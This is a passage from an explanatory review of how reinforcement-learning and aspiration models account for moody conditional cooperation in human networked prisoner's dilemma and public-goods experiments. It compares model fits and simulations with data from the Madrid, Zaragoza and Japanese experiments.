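| Defected, 5% | 4% | 1% | 0.3% |

Cooperative neighbours raise Ana's payoff, and a higher payoff strengthens her tendency to repeat her last move. She therefore seems to reciprocate after cooperating and to exploit her neighbours after defecting. As the last row shows, the response after defection can look flat because most players who have just defected already have a low p, which can't fall much further. In the simulations, players also made the opposite move by mistake 20 percent of the time, which hides small differences near zero.

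In simulations with 100 players and 25 rounds, the moody pattern appeared when the aspiration lay between 0, the payoff for being exploited, and 1, the payoff for mutual defection. It still appeared when up to half the players always defected. With an aspiration of 2, mutual defection disappointed players and the pattern disappeared. With an aspiration of −1, every payoff satisfied them and the pattern mostly disappeared.

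These results come from simulations, and Ezaki and colleagues did not fit their model to human choices. Their range of aspirations also doesn't apply directly to the Madrid and Zaragoza games, where players earned nothing from mutual defection or from cooperating with a defector.

### Aspirations and foregone payoffs

EWA also compares received payoffs with a standard. In the Madrid game, let x be the share of Ana's neighbours who cooperated. If Ana cooperated, she received 7x per neighbour and could have received 10x by defecting. EWA therefore moves her towards cooperating by 7x − 10δx before the division by N, so the standard for her payoff is 10δx.

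| Ana's last move | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 7x | 2x | −3x |
| Defected | −10x | −6.5x | −3x |

As in the two-player game, when δ is low enough (here below 0.7), cooperative neighbours make a cooperator more likely to cooperate and a defector more likely to defect. Plain EWA can therefore produce the moody pattern at the usual δ estimates of around 0.5, but belief learning cannot.

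EWA's standard changes at once with the neighbours' moves, while an adapting aspiration slowly follows the player's own past payoffs. If everyone keeps cooperating, Ana's aspiration climbs towards 7 and she stays content, because she never considers the 10 she could have had. At δ = 0.8, EWA's standard is 8 in the same rounds and keeps pushing her towards defection. In simulations of two-player games in *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels* (2011), aspirations settled at the mutual-cooperation payoff, but pairs whose aspirations were below the mutual-defection payoff kept defecting unless an accidental move disturbed them.

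Realpe-Gómez and colleagues modelled the pattern differently. They set δ and κ to 1 and added a social norm to the utility. The norm favours cooperation more strongly if the player has just cooperated, if her neighbours have, and especially if both have. The model reproduced the Zaragoza decline in cooperation from 60 to 35 percent and the responses to neighbours. Without the extra term for both having cooperated, those responses would have the same slope after cooperation and after defection. This is partly because they set δ to 1. At δ = 0.5, the slopes in the table differ by 8.5 even without a norm.

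### Fitting the models to people

Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior*, tested the explanation on 200 Japanese students in groups of four. Everyone played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, choosing one move per round that applied to all three partners, and 20 rounds of a public-goods game with r = 0.4. Half kept the same partners within each game, and the other half changed partners every round.

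The researchers compared four models by AIC, where lower is better. In one, players respond only to the others' cooperation. In the moody model, they also respond to their own last move. The other two are Bush–Mosteller and a version of Roth and Erev's model, which resembles EWA at δ = 0.

| Game and partners | Others' cooperation only | Moody | Bush–Mosteller | Roth–Erev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, fixed | 2,423 | 2,037 | 1,901 | 1,899 |
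| Prisoner's dilemma, changing | 2,279 | 1,869 | 1,522 | 1,611 |
| Public goods, fixed | 1,316 | 715 | 820 | 745 |
| Public goods, changing | 757 | −160 | −218 | −222 |

Reinforcement predicted students' moves best except in public-goods games with fixed partners. Its advantage in the prisoner's dilemma with fixed partners was modest. The typical probability assigned to a student's actual move was 59 percent under the moody model and 61 percent under either reinforcement model.

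The estimated aspirations are a problem for Ezaki and colleagues' explanation. They fell below the lowest possible payoff in both games, so every payoff counted as satisfactory and reinforced the move that produced it. In Ezaki and colleagues' simulations, such low aspirations mostly eliminated the moody pattern. The reinforcement models may have done well largely because they carry information about a player's habits, while the moody model uses only the previous round. Horita and colleagues could have tested this with a model that reinforces every move equally, regardless of its payoff, but they did not include one.

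They also fitted directional learning, which had performed best in Burton-Chellew and colleagues' public-goods study, but it did worse than all four models. They attribute the disagreement mainly to the studies' different statistical methods.

The students' behavior also differed somewhat from the original pattern. In the prisoner's dilemma with fixed partners, students cooperated more when others cooperated more, even if they had just defected themselves. Their own last move changed their overall level of cooperation but did not significantly change how strongly they responded to others. With changing partners, this response disappeared in the prisoner's dilemma but remained, though weaker, in the public-goods game.

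Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, challenged the earlier finding about imitation. They compared players who could see their neighbours' payoffs with players who couldn't, and found that the first group imitated neighbours who were more successful. A rule that uses only a player's own payoff can't produce this difference between the groups.

### The same average from different people

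The reshuffled part of Grujić and colleagues' experiment is the hardest evidence to explain with payoff-only learning. A player who reacts only to her last payoff should respond the same way whether or not her neighbours are about to change. But when neighbours changed every round, students who had just cooperated became less likely to cooperate again as more neighbours cooperated, the reverse of their response with fixed neighbours. The original response returned when the same students had fixed neighbours again, so experience alone can't explain the reversal. The students seem to have considered whom they would meet next, even though average cooperation settled near 20 percent in all three parts.

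A simulation can match the average level of cooperation without reproducing the differences between players. When Grujić and colleagues gave all simulated players the same moody response, cooperation settled at 28 percent for the first part and 22 percent for the third, close to the experimental figures. But the simulated players' earnings were too similar, and too few players nearly always cooperated or defected. In the experiment, 15 students defected in every round of the first part, and 33 did so in the third. Simulations that included such players in the numbers observed also reproduced the spread, and average cooperation barely changed, at 28 and 23 percent.

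Realpe-Gómez, Vilone and colleagues found the same in *Learning Dynamics and Norm Psychology Supports Human Cooperation* (2018), where they simulated 625 separate players with the norm model. Many parameter values reproduced the average, but the distribution across players and the responses to neighbours were harder to match. *Social imitation vs strategic choice, or consensus vs cooperation* (2014) presents a model that mixes social imitation with strategic choice. It also produced a pattern resembling moody conditional cooperation, but only temporarily, before everyone cooperated.

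Fixed differences between people can bias pooled estimates of δ and can also produce part of the moody pattern. Realpe-Gómez and colleagues approximate the spread of cooperation probabilities in their simulated population with a curve that averages one third. If real people had those probabilities, kept them fixed and ignored their neighbours, those who had just cooperated would cooperate again 43 percent of the time, while those who had just defected would cooperate 29 percent of the time.

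Players' response to their neighbours vanished when Grujić and colleagues shuffled the players' positions in the data, so fixed habits can't explain it. But the shuffling leaves each person's sequence of moves intact, so it can't show how much habit contributes to the difference between how often people cooperate after cooperating and after defecting. That would require estimates for each person, and Cimini and Sánchez considered the individual records too noisy to provide them.
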